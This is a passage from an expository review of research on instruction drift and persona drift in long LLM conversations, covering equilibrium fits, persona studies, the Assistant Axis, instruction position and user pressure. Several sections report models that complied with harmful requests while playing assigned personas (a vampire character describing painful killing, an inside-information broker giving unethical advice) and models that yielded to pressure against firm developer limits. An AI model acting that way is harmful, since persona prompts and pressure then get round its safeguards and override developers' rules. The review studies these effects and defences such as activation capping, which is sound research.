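A negative slope is weak evidence of a restoring force, because pure noise also produces a negative slope. Suppose the divergence in each round is a fixed average plus a random error, and the errors in different rounds are unrelated. An unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one, because the next value is likely to be nearer the average. If the errors have variance σ², the covariance between the level and the next change is −σ². Dividing by the variance of the level, σ², gives a slope of −1. The change is the difference between two errors, so its variance is 2σ². The regression line explains half of that variance, so R² is 0.5.

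Without reminders, the fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B match this prediction almost exactly, with slopes of −0.957 and −1.049 and an R² of 0.494 for both. In that case, −a/b is little more than the average divergence over the run, and the fit can arise without anything pulling the model back to that average.

The method can produce an equilibrium estimate even when no equilibrium exists. For example, suppose the divergence rises by one point every round without limit, and random errors have a standard deviation of four, about the scatter in the Llama 3.1 70B data. Over eight rounds, the fitted slope would still be roughly −0.9, and the estimated equilibrium would be about one point above the average. Eight rounds give only seven changes to fit, too few to distinguish a slow, steady rise from a stable level. The paper's rank correlations between level and change are all possible with seven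 data points, which suggests that each fit used no more than seven.

One of the fits contradicts the theory. In the linear model, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b, and the equilibrium is stable only if this factor is between −1 and 1. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the factor is −1.444, so the divergence would overshoot the equilibrium each round and land further away than before.

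The mathematical bound in the paper has a separate problem. It states that

|D_t − D\*| ≤ λ^t |D_0 − D\*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. Without reminders this is a standard result: the effect of the starting point fades, and only the noise keeps the divergence away from equilibrium. But it assumes the restoring force that the study set out to demonstrate. When reminders are stronger than the noise limit, so that δ̄ exceeds ε, the last term is negative. The inequality then fails at the very start, because at t = 0 it requires a distance to be smaller than itself. As t grows, the whole right-hand side becomes negative, which no distance can be. Strong reminders are exactly the case for which the paper uses the bound to argue that the equilibrium shifts downwards.

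A reminder reduces the divergence itself, and the error comes from treating it as reducing the distance from the old equilibrium. The error is easy to fix for a linear model with a stable equilibrium and a constant reminder in every round. In that case, the equilibrium falls by δ/|b|, and the noise determines how far the divergence strays from the new level. The claim that reminders can lower the equilibrium is therefore reasonable, but the published bound doesn't establish it.

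A constant divergence from GPT-4.1 would not settle whether the tested model drifted. Both models read the same conversation, so GPT-4.1 could drift in the same way and leave the difference between them unchanged. A small model may also differ considerably from GPT-4.1 in its first reply, for reasons unrelated to drift.

Adherence must eventually level off because it cannot fall below zero. Gemma2 27B's scores on style rules changed little between 25 and 50 rounds, but only because they had already fallen to 9%. An equilibrium is useful only if the model still follows the instruction most of the time, and neither SEQUOR's averages nor the eight-round runs show that this is typical.

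More recent models have not settled at a stable level within the lengths tested either. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models to play students with symptoms of ADHD, so it tested assigned roles rather than format rules. Without reminders, ratings of the symptoms fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54 over 28 turns, or 14 rounds. They fell about eight points between the first two measurements, then about 2.4 points at each later one. Fixed reminders slowed the later decline by 22–38% but did not stop it. The paper notes that this doesn't directly contradict *Drift No More?*, because the two measure different things, and that longer conversations might still reveal a stable level.

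## Assigned personas and the default assistant character over long conversations

The simulated students with ADHD were *assigned personas*, characters that a model is prompted to play. A chat model without such a prompt also has a recognisable character, usually a polite and helpful assistant that describes itself as an AI. Developers produce this *default assistant character* by training the model further after it has learned to predict text, so the character needs no instructions in the context window.

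An assigned persona and the default assistant character can both change during a conversation, in opposite directions. A model told to play a pirate may begin to sound like the ordinary assistant, while a model that began as the ordinary assistant may begin to sound like something else. Researchers call both changes "persona drift", but only the first is instruction drift, because only the pirate persona depends on a standing instruction. To detect a change in the default character, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour with its own behaviour in another context, such as a fresh chat.

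### Fictional characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested assigned personas in dialogues of just over 100 rounds. They gave seven models system prompts for eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The prompts told the model to stay in character and not to reveal that it was an AI, even if asked directly.

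Each character took part in two kinds of dialogue. Persona-directed dialogues were interviews, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" Goal-oriented dialogues used requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. Even the longest dialogues fit well within the models' context windows, so the persona prompt was always available.

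The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to after the last, and added the same test questions at each cut, in effect as forked probes. They also asked each model the same questions without a persona, as a baseline.

A judge model rated the replies in the dialogues for knowledge, style and staying in character. In goal-oriented dialogues, all three ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews they were significantly lower only in the final rounds.

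Some of this difference may come from the requests themselves, since a request for a shortbread recipe gives a model playing Lestat fewer chances to show the character than a question about childhood. The attached test questions allow a fairer comparison because they were the same after both kinds of dialogue. Answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards the baseline, particularly after goal-oriented dialogue, but answers about the character's history and expertise got worse after both kinds, with no significant difference between them.

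Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used software to find word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the baseline's. Gaston, the boastful villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, tended to use "Magnificent", while the baseline used phrases like "As an AI". By the end of the dialogues, the number of these patterns had fallen by 41%. The characters' answers had become more like the baseline's rather than random.

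The same happened with harmful requests. Models with a persona initially complied more often than the baseline did, but they refused more often as the dialogue grew. When asked how to kill someone painfully, Gemma 3 27B answered in Lestat's voice at the start of a conversation but refused after 102 rounds of interview.

A developer might welcome that change, but a return to default behaviour would ruin our algebra tutor. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give a similar example of a tutor that should teach by asking questions but slips into explaining. They did not test tutors, so the example is an extrapolation from tests of fictional characters.

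Refusals of harmless requests also rose, but only in the interviews. This doesn't look like a return to the baseline, because the personas already refused them more often than the baseline did. Some of these refusals were in character. For example, when asked for Minnie Mouse's address after 102 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied, "I'm Juno MacGuff, not some Disney character's personal assistant."

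Larger models lost less of their persona, but the loss was still significant in the largest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that their dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats, so the early decline in goal-oriented dialogue is more relevant to ordinary use than the models' behavior at round 100.

### The default character in coding sessions

Ding and colleagues studied the default character in 57 real sessions between people and coding agents. The sessions came from 29 donors and ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. At several points in each session, the researchers forked the conversation and asked unrelated questions in the fork. Their main measure used five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?"

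A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that began "I don't have personal preferences or favorites in the way humans do" could score 3, while one that simply chose Python and gave reasons scored 0.

As a control, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler text that had the same number of characters and the same turn structure. The drift gap is the average difference between the two scores:

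Δ = (1/n) Σ (F_i − S_i)

Here n is the number of questions, F_i is the score on question i after filler, and S_i is the score after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. The two contexts were equally long, so the gap must come at least partly from their content.

In a separate set of controls, the gap was 0.20 relative to filler and 0.68 relative to an empty context. The filler itself evidently changed the answers, so the published gaps understate how much a model's answers have changed since the start of a session.

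Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, and 17 of them had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude had written the agent's side of this session, so models from other companies were continuing another model's transcript. For them, the result shows how readily they pick up Claude's manner, but not how much they would change in a session of their own.

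The scoring also assumes that every model's default character disclaims personal preferences. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, which Ding and colleagues treat as an exception that needs explaining. But its score after filler was only 0.88, so it could not fall much, and stating preferences may be part of its default character. Opus 4.1 did change on another test, in which the researchers asked for a single terminal command with no introduction or formatting. It complied 17.5 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler.

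#### How much depends on the judge

GPT-5 rescored 190 of the answers and gave the same score as Sonnet 4.6 to 61% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. But the average gap was 0.32 under both judges, so their disagreements over individual answers largely cancelled out.

This did not hold when the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165. But results from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, with a combined estimate of only 0.037, so whether Sonnet 5 drifts on this measure depends on the judge.

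Differences between models are more reliable. All the judges found larger gaps for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In tests added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models are not always more stable.

#### An early change that lasts

Most of the drift came early. The table shows the gap at selected steps in the session used to compare models.

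| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Each figure has a wide margin of error, roughly 0.4 either way for most of the models, so the small movements after step 25 mean little. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first.

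Compaction did not reset the character either. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fits the study's finding that shuffled and unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real session did. If any stretch of coding work has this effect, the text that remains after compaction may be enough to sustain it.

Models that otherwise drifted strongly still gave stable answers about what they were, with a gap of only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?" A short reminder that the model was an AI without preferences raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. That reminder nearly stated the right answers, but similarly structured exchanges about unit conversion or headings for notes also raised the score, to 2.00 and 1.90 respectively. Any brief, orderly interruption seems to restore some of the assistant's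 default manner.

### The Assistant Axis

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in these numbers that distinguishes the default assistant from other characters. They used three open-weight models that were not at the frontier: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

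The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a jester, a lawyer or a ghost, and had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt. That gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that were not in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector, or list of numbers, for each role. They did the same for answers in the model's default character. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default vector d and the average of the R role vectors r_i:

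a = d − (1/R) Σ r_i

Projecting a new reply's activations onto this axis gives a number that is higher when the model is closer to its default assistant character.

Subtracting any two averages will produce some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked that this one was meaningful. They analysed the role vectors without the default and found that these varied most along a direction with ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models. Changing the activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

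#### Which conversations move a model

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models, which had no system prompt, stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Practical questions and requests for edits kept them in their default character, while emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away from it.

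The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. This suggests that the model mostly responds to what the user has just written, and a steady decline over a therapy-like conversation may partly reflect increasingly intimate messages. The effect of the latest message is hard to separate from that of the earlier conversation, which also influences what the user writes.

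The finding may also explain why assigned personas faded sooner in goal-oriented dialogue, which is full of practical requests. In one example, a prompt made Qwen 3 32B play a broker of inside information, and at first it gave unethical advice. A series of requests for explanations brought its activations back to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

Models further from the assistant end of the axis were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. But the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model is from the default assistant, but it is hard to tell from that distance which other character the model has taken on.

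Lu and colleagues could limit this movement with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

h is the model's activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the position along the axis is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant direction, but it changes nothing if the position is already above 5. Capping at several layers reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that exploit personas, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

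Coding kept Lu's models near the assistant end, but Ding and colleagues found changes after coding sessions. These results may not conflict, because Lu's team measured activations while the models were helping with code, whereas Ding's asked personal questions afterwards. Ding and colleagues also tried moving Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end after a coding session. Its position on the axis recovered but the judge's score fell slightly, so the axis and the judge's scale evidently measure different aspects of the default character.

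### When models talk to each other

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The researchers converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other, and removed the part due to the topic.

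When models debated copies of themselves, their replies began in much the same region and then moved apart, with each model ending in its own region. This also happened when the researchers gave them no side to argue. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, states in which a system tends to settle. Repeated runs ended in similar places, but the researchers did not disturb the conversations to see whether they would return to those places, and 20 turns are too few to show that the models would have stayed there.

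Different models drew each other out of these regions, though not equally. If s_A and s_B are the points where models A and B end when each talks to itself, and m is where A ends when it talks to B, the pull on A is:

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A value of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it has moved the full distance in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. The models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's usual endpoint, so the result was more than a blend of two styles.

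Some models also drifted from the position they were told to argue. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they were arguing, and GPT models arguing against a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok 4.1 held a strong position throughout.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, according to Ko and Geiping. Neither copy was instructed to behave this way. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied with slightly more warmth than it received, so small tendencies grew with every turn.

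### What a return to the default explains

If models revert to their default character, an assigned persona should drift toward that default. Results for the fictional characters and for simpler styles both fit this prediction. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns. The sarcastic personas generally became less hostile, especially with DeepSeek and GPT, and the cold ones became warmer in all three models.

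That study compared each persona with the same model's default behaviour at the same point in a conversation, which matters because the default can change too. If the default assistant also grows warmer over 100 turns, a cold persona could grow warmer without getting any closer to the default. The study found that the distance between the personas and the default shrank.

If personas revert to the default character, those close to it should also change least. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* left out student personas with few ADHD symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. This is weak support for reversion, since a persona that starts with few symptoms can't lose many.

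Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a persona prompt loses influence because the growing conversation dilutes it, but they did not test this. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites studies in which models still gave answers that fitted their persona when asked directly, although their spontaneous behaviour had drifted. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) makes a related distinction between a persona that is only described in the conversation and one that the system prompt also supports.

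Models can also take on their partner's traits, as happened in Li and colleagues' self-chat, and reversion does not explain this. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, attribute part of it to confusion about who said what. They relabelled the history so that each model saw its own messages marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. This reduced persona drift in all three models they tested, and human reviewers no longer found cases of one model echoing the other. Relabelling does not weaken the default character, so at least some of the original drift must have had a cause other than reversion.

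"The default" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the assistant in a new chat or the assistant after an equally long conversation. In the goal-oriented dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the quality of answers to general requests eventually fell with and without a persona, although the judge's scores agreed only slightly with a human rater's on this measure. If our algebra tutor reverts to the default in round 30, it behaves as the assistant does after 29 rounds of algebra, which may differ from how the assistant behaves in a new chat.

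## How the place of an instruction in the context affects adherence

By round 30, 29 rounds of text separate the algebra tutor's rule from the reply the model is about to write. If the model now follows the rule less closely, distance may be the reason, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the conversation.

Four variables matter here: the distance from the instruction to the reply, the instruction's position counted from the start of the context, the total length of the context, and the role of the message that carries the instruction, such as system or user. Simple arithmetic ties the first three together. If an instruction is p tokens from the start and d tokens from the reply, the total length is roughly

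L = p + d

An experiment therefore can't change only one of these. It can hold one fixed while the other two change:

- Leave the instruction at the start and add text after it. Position stays the same, while distance and length grow together, as they do in an ordinary conversation.
- Keep the instruction next to the request and add text in front of both. Distance stays the same, while position and length grow.
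- Move the instruction around within a text of fixed length. As its position increases, its distance from the reply shrinks.

The effect of a message's role is easier to isolate because a researcher can send the same words in nearly the same place, once as a system message and once as a user message.

### Finding a fact and obeying a rule

Early research on position mostly tested whether a model could find a fact. The best-known result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), as summarised in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Models answered questions about a set of documents and looked up entries in long lists. They were most accurate when the item they needed was at the very beginning or the very end of the input, and noticeably less accurate when it was in the middle.

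*The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites this result to explain how instructions get lost, but finding a fact is a different task from obeying a rule. A question about a fact usually contains words that point to it. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models a long description of an invented universe and asked "What is the name of the star in the Flasb system?" The word "Flasb" points to the right entry. When a student asks the algebra tutor to solve an equation, nothing in the request points to the rule against giving answers.

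These cues make a large difference even for facts. Kutomanov describes NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the fact share no words, so the model has to connect them by meaning. On texts of 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half what they scored on short texts.

A model also needs a fact only once, when someone asks for it, whereas a standing instruction applies across many replies and often goes against what the model would otherwise write. For similar reasons, McMillan (2026) suggests in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that the U-shape may not apply to rules that are always in force.

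Current models find facts much better than those of 2023. In Eliav's test, all five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recalled at least 98% of the facts in texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. In the longest texts, of up to 512,000 tokens, Gemini recalled 93–100%, depending on the format of the text, and Sonnet 67–87%. Many of Sonnet's failures at that length were statements that it had insufficient information, although the fact was in the text. Eliav did not test rule-following at these lengths, so good recall doesn't show that the models would have followed a rule.

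### Length when there is nothing to find

A model can also do worse in a long context even when it can find the information it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short arithmetic, general-knowledge and coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

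To rule out distraction, the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces. In one example, the problem gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model repeated all three equations correctly, then concluded that x3 could not be determined because x2 was unknown.

Two further versions separate the effect of length from that of distance. In the first, the researchers moved the blank spaces in front of the problem, so the facts were right next to the question regardless of input length. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B, so distance from the facts can't be the only cause.

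In the second, they put the filler back in the gap but blocked the models from attending to it. The models could attend to the same words as in the short version, and only the position numbers differed, placing the facts and the question thousands of tokens apart. Llama's score on coding problems fell from 57% to 7%, and Mistral's from 35% to 27%. These losses suggest that the cause is how the models encode position, and Du and colleagues connect them with training that included too few long gaps.

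The commercial models in the study mostly lost less. With 30,000 spaces in the gap, GPT-4o lost seven points on arithmetic and one on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained six on arithmetic. The figures for Claude are less reliable because the published table has identical rows for two different tasks. All of these models are now old, and the study tested problem-solving rather than instruction-following. For instruction drift, it shows only that a longer context can reduce performance even without competing text.

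### Early and late items in a list

The most direct way to test position is to give a model many similar instructions at once and see which ones it drops. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with a benchmark called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 particular words, with a separate instruction for each word. They divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the error rate for the first third, so a ratio above 1 means the model dropped more of the late instructions than the early ones.

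With few instructions the ratio was close to 1. It peaked at around 150–200 instructions and then fell, mostly to between 1.0 and 1.5 above 300. Jaroslawicz and colleagues interpret the fall as a shift from selective to uniform failure once a model is overwhelmed. Part of the fall may be arithmetic, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A model that misses 80% of the first third of the instructions can't have a ratio above 1.25, however strongly it favours early instructions.

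*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) agrees with the lower end of this range. With lists of up to ten instructions, it found no consistent link between an instruction's place and whether models followed it. The upper end is probably higher now. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reran IFScale on 2026 models and reports the improvement stated in its title. If early items gain an advantage when a model is near its limit, newer models should show that advantage only with much longer lists.

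McMillan tested the effect of position with a single rule in a realistic setting. At the start of each session, coding agents read a configuration file that sets out a team's conventions. McMillan's rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Agents without the rule never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so every occurrence from agents with the rule was a response to it. McMillan placed the rule at one of five positions in a 250-line file. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied.

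| Line of the file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

The differences could be due to chance, and there is no sign of a U-shaped pattern. The study could have missed an effect smaller than about six percentage points. File length, from 25 to 500 lines, also made no detectable difference.

The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function. At this rate, an agent that starts at 75% compliance would drop to 56% after 15 more functions. But the decline varied by task. It was steep when the agent built a new analytics page, milder when it reworked a sidebar, and absent on average when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test.

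Moving the rule from line 2 to line 250 brings it closer to the agent's code, and writing more functions takes it further away, but only writing more functions went with a clear change in adherence. One possible reason is that once some of the new functions lack the comment, the agent may follow them as examples, much as the chat models in the experiments by Robinette and colleagues followed the example of earlier replies.

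### System prompt or user message

Eliav tested whether models follow rules more closely when the rules are in the system prompt. Five models each received between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as an exact closing sentence and words to include or avoid. The rules were either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, with the system prompt left empty in the second case. Both placements put the rules just before the essay task, so the message role was almost the only difference.

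Putting 160 rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt worked better for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 6.6 percentage points, and for one Qwen model, by 5.1. It worked worse for Gemini 3.5 Flash, by 8.7 points, and slightly worse for another Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. A separate fault may explain part of Gemini's result. When the rules were in prose or a table, some of its replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like internal rule-checking.

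With 80 rules, almost no reply from any model satisfied every rule, wherever the rules were placed in the context. A model can follow individual rules reliably and still rarely satisfy them all, since one that follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time would satisfy every rule in only 1.7% of its replies.

*The Compliance Gap* compared identical instructions about how to carry out a task across more places in the context. Models followed them 26% of the time when they appeared in a tool description and 65% of the time when they were repeated. Compliance fell between these rates when the instructions were in the system prompt or the user's message. What an instruction required accounted for four times as much of the variation in compliance as where it was placed.

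Role matters more when two instructions conflict. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as two ways of capitalising the same field names. They kept the wording fixed and varied only how the instructions were delivered. They tested most models with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 26 configurations.

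When two conflicting instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed either. When each instruction had its own message, that share was only 23–63%, and models followed the later one more often in most configurations. This may help explain why models followed early instructions better within a single prompt in IFScale, but follow older instructions less well in long conversations.

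Laddha and colleagues also sent the developer's instruction first, either in a real system message or in a user message labelled as the developer's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the instruction prevailed less often when it was in the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations. This may be due to position rather than role, because the models' chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system message, so a policy in a user message comes after them. The real system message had no such disadvantage in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

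OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to give system and developer messages priority. When these models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they followed the developer's more often than the later one, but the Qwen models did not. These tests measure which of two conflicting instructions a model follows in a short exchange, and the role of the message may matter less for a rule that nothing contradicts.

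### Repeating the instruction near the reply

Repeating the instruction next to the latest request directly tests how distance in a conversation affects adherence. This makes the context slightly longer, so if adherence recovers, length alone can't have caused the loss. In SEQUOR, models followed a replacement rule well even in round 41, which also suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

Epstein and colleagues did this in 2024 with their MMMT-IF benchmark, where users add up to six rules over a conversation about images. The researchers appended all the rules so far to the end of the input, while leaving the originals in place. The share of rules that the models followed rose by an average of 22.3 percentage points:

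| Model | Rules only where the user gave them | Rules also at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

The models could evidently follow most of these rules, and Epstein and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lay in retrieving them from the conversation. Repeating the rules shortened the distance, but it also gathered scattered rules into one list and gave the model a second copy of each. Isolating the effect of distance would require moving a single rule without duplicating it.

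*DIAL* (2026) measured the effect of repetition at each turn. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, received an instruction to work a given concept, such as characters from superhero stories, into its answers. It then answered ten unrelated questions in one conversation. Judge models rated how strongly each answer expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Condition | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 10 |
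|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Instruction in every message | – | – | 1.27 |

Without any instruction, the tenth answer scored 0.16, so an instruction given once had almost no effect by then.

Almost two-thirds of the loss had happened by the second answer, when only one exchange separated the instruction from the new question. A gradual effect of distance would have spread the loss over more answers. The instruction came in the same message as the first question, so the model may have applied it only to that question. If so, much of the drop comes from a misunderstanding about how long the instruction was meant to last, not from drift.

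A second method in the same study avoids that ambiguity. The researchers adjusted the model's activations towards the concept at every token instead of putting the concept in the text. This adjustment has no position in the context, so it is never far from the reply. Its score still fell from 1.55 in the first answer to 0.69 in the tenth, so something other than distance must have weakened it. The researchers had trained the adjustment only on single questions. When they retrained it with unrelated earlier turns in half of the examples, the quality of the answers, which includes how well they express the concept, stayed high through all ten turns. Like the results from Du and colleagues, this suggests that some of the harm comes from contexts longer than those in training.

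### Primacy and recency in human memory

The U-shape in *Lost in the Middle* resembles a familiar finding about human memory. People who hear a list of 20 words and then recall as many as they can, in any order, do best on the first few and the last few. Psychologists call these advantages *primacy* and *recency*. A common explanation is that people have more chances to rehearse the first words, while the last ones are still in short-term memory when recall begins. If people have to count backwards for half a minute before recalling the list, most of the recency advantage disappears and the primacy advantage remains.

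The early-item advantage in IFScale resembles the primacy effect in human memory, but rehearsal can't explain it in the same way, because the whole list stays in the model's input while it writes. Leaving out the 180th required word is more like skipping a line on a written list than forgetting an item. Models also differ in which end of the list they follow better. Kutomanov cites an experiment with 3 to 20 required words in which GPT-4 favoured the early words and Llama 3 8B the late ones.

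## Telling spontaneous drift from user pressure and from changed instructions

A rule's distance from the reply is only one possible reason for a late lapse, because users also argue against rules and change them. When the algebra tutor writes out an answer in round 30, any of these may have happened:

- *Spontaneous drift*: the model follows the rule less reliably than before, although the user has neither asked it to break the rule nor argued against it.
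- *Yielding to pressure*: the rule is still in force, but the user asks, argues or insists until the model breaks it.
- *Following a changed instruction*: someone entitled to change or withdraw the rule has done so, and the model acts accordingly.

A reply that departs from the original system prompt can look the same whether the model drifted spontaneously, yielded to user pressure or followed a changed instruction. Following a changed instruction is correct behaviour. Yielding to pressure is a failure, but it can happen in round 1 as well as in round 30, so it is evidence of drift only if the same pressure works more often later in the conversation.

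### One rule and several verdicts

Suppose the rule is "Answer in under 50 words", and in round 12 the model writes a 300-word reply about mortgages. Whether this is spontaneous drift depends on who set the rule and what the user has just written.

| Who set the rule | The user's message in round 12 | Verdict on the long reply |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in round 1 | "Explain in detail how a mortgage works." | Correct: the user has changed the instruction |
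| The developer, as a default that users may change | "Explain in detail how a mortgage works." | Correct |
| The developer, as a firm limit | "Explain in detail how a mortgage works." | Yielding |
| The user or the developer | "How does a mortgage work?" | A lapse with nobody pushing |

A user who set a word limit and then asks for one detailed explanation may want a single exception or may no longer want the limit at all. If the user next asks "What is a deposit?", it is unclear whether the limit applies again. A fair test therefore needs an explicit change, such as "From now on, ignore the word limit."

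If the developer set the rule, the model has to judge how firm it is, because system prompts often give no reason. A length limit is firm if replies are sent as text messages, but it may not be if it was set for style. When the limit is firm, the model can still help by giving a short explanation and offering to continue in further messages.

The model's own behaviour cannot change the rule. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the model's earlier replies below both the system prompt and the user's messages. Eleven overlong replies in a row may make a twelfth more likely, but the length limit still applies.

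A lapse without user pressure counts as drift only if the model follows the limit more often when asked the same question in the first round.

### Crossing length with pressure

A researcher can separate these explanations with a *crossed design*, which varies the length of the conversation and the pressure on the model independently. To test the developer's firm limit of 50 words, for example, half of the conversations have a short history and half a long one. Each ends with either a neutral question or a message in which the user presses for a longer answer. The adherence figures below are invented.

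| | Neutral final message | Pressing final message |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 95% | 80% |
| Long history | 90% | 50% |

With neutral messages, a long history lowers adherence by 5 percentage points, which is spontaneous drift. With a short history, pressure lowers it by 15 points. If the two effects simply added up, adherence with both would be 95 − 5 − 15 = 75%. The actual figure is 50%, so the combination costs a further 25 points. This extra loss is the *interaction*:

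(50 − 80) − (90 − 95) = −25

In this example, a long conversation does little harm by itself but makes the model much more susceptible to pressure. A study that compared only short neutral conversations with long pressing ones would show a 45-point fall but could not separate the effects of length, pressure and their interaction. Averaging over the columns would also be misleading, because the resulting length effect of 17.5 points is more than three times the effect for a user who never pushes.

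The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Because percentages near 100 have little room to rise, many statisticians would use log-odds. Adding the two separate effects on that scale predicts 65% instead of 75%, which makes the interaction smaller, though 50% is still well below the prediction.

The long history must contain no earlier pushes. Otherwise, the model in the long condition has faced 30 pushes and the model in the short condition only one, so the comparison again mixes length with pressure. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) varies length in a controlled way by asking models the same 999 yes-or-no questions either alone or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns.

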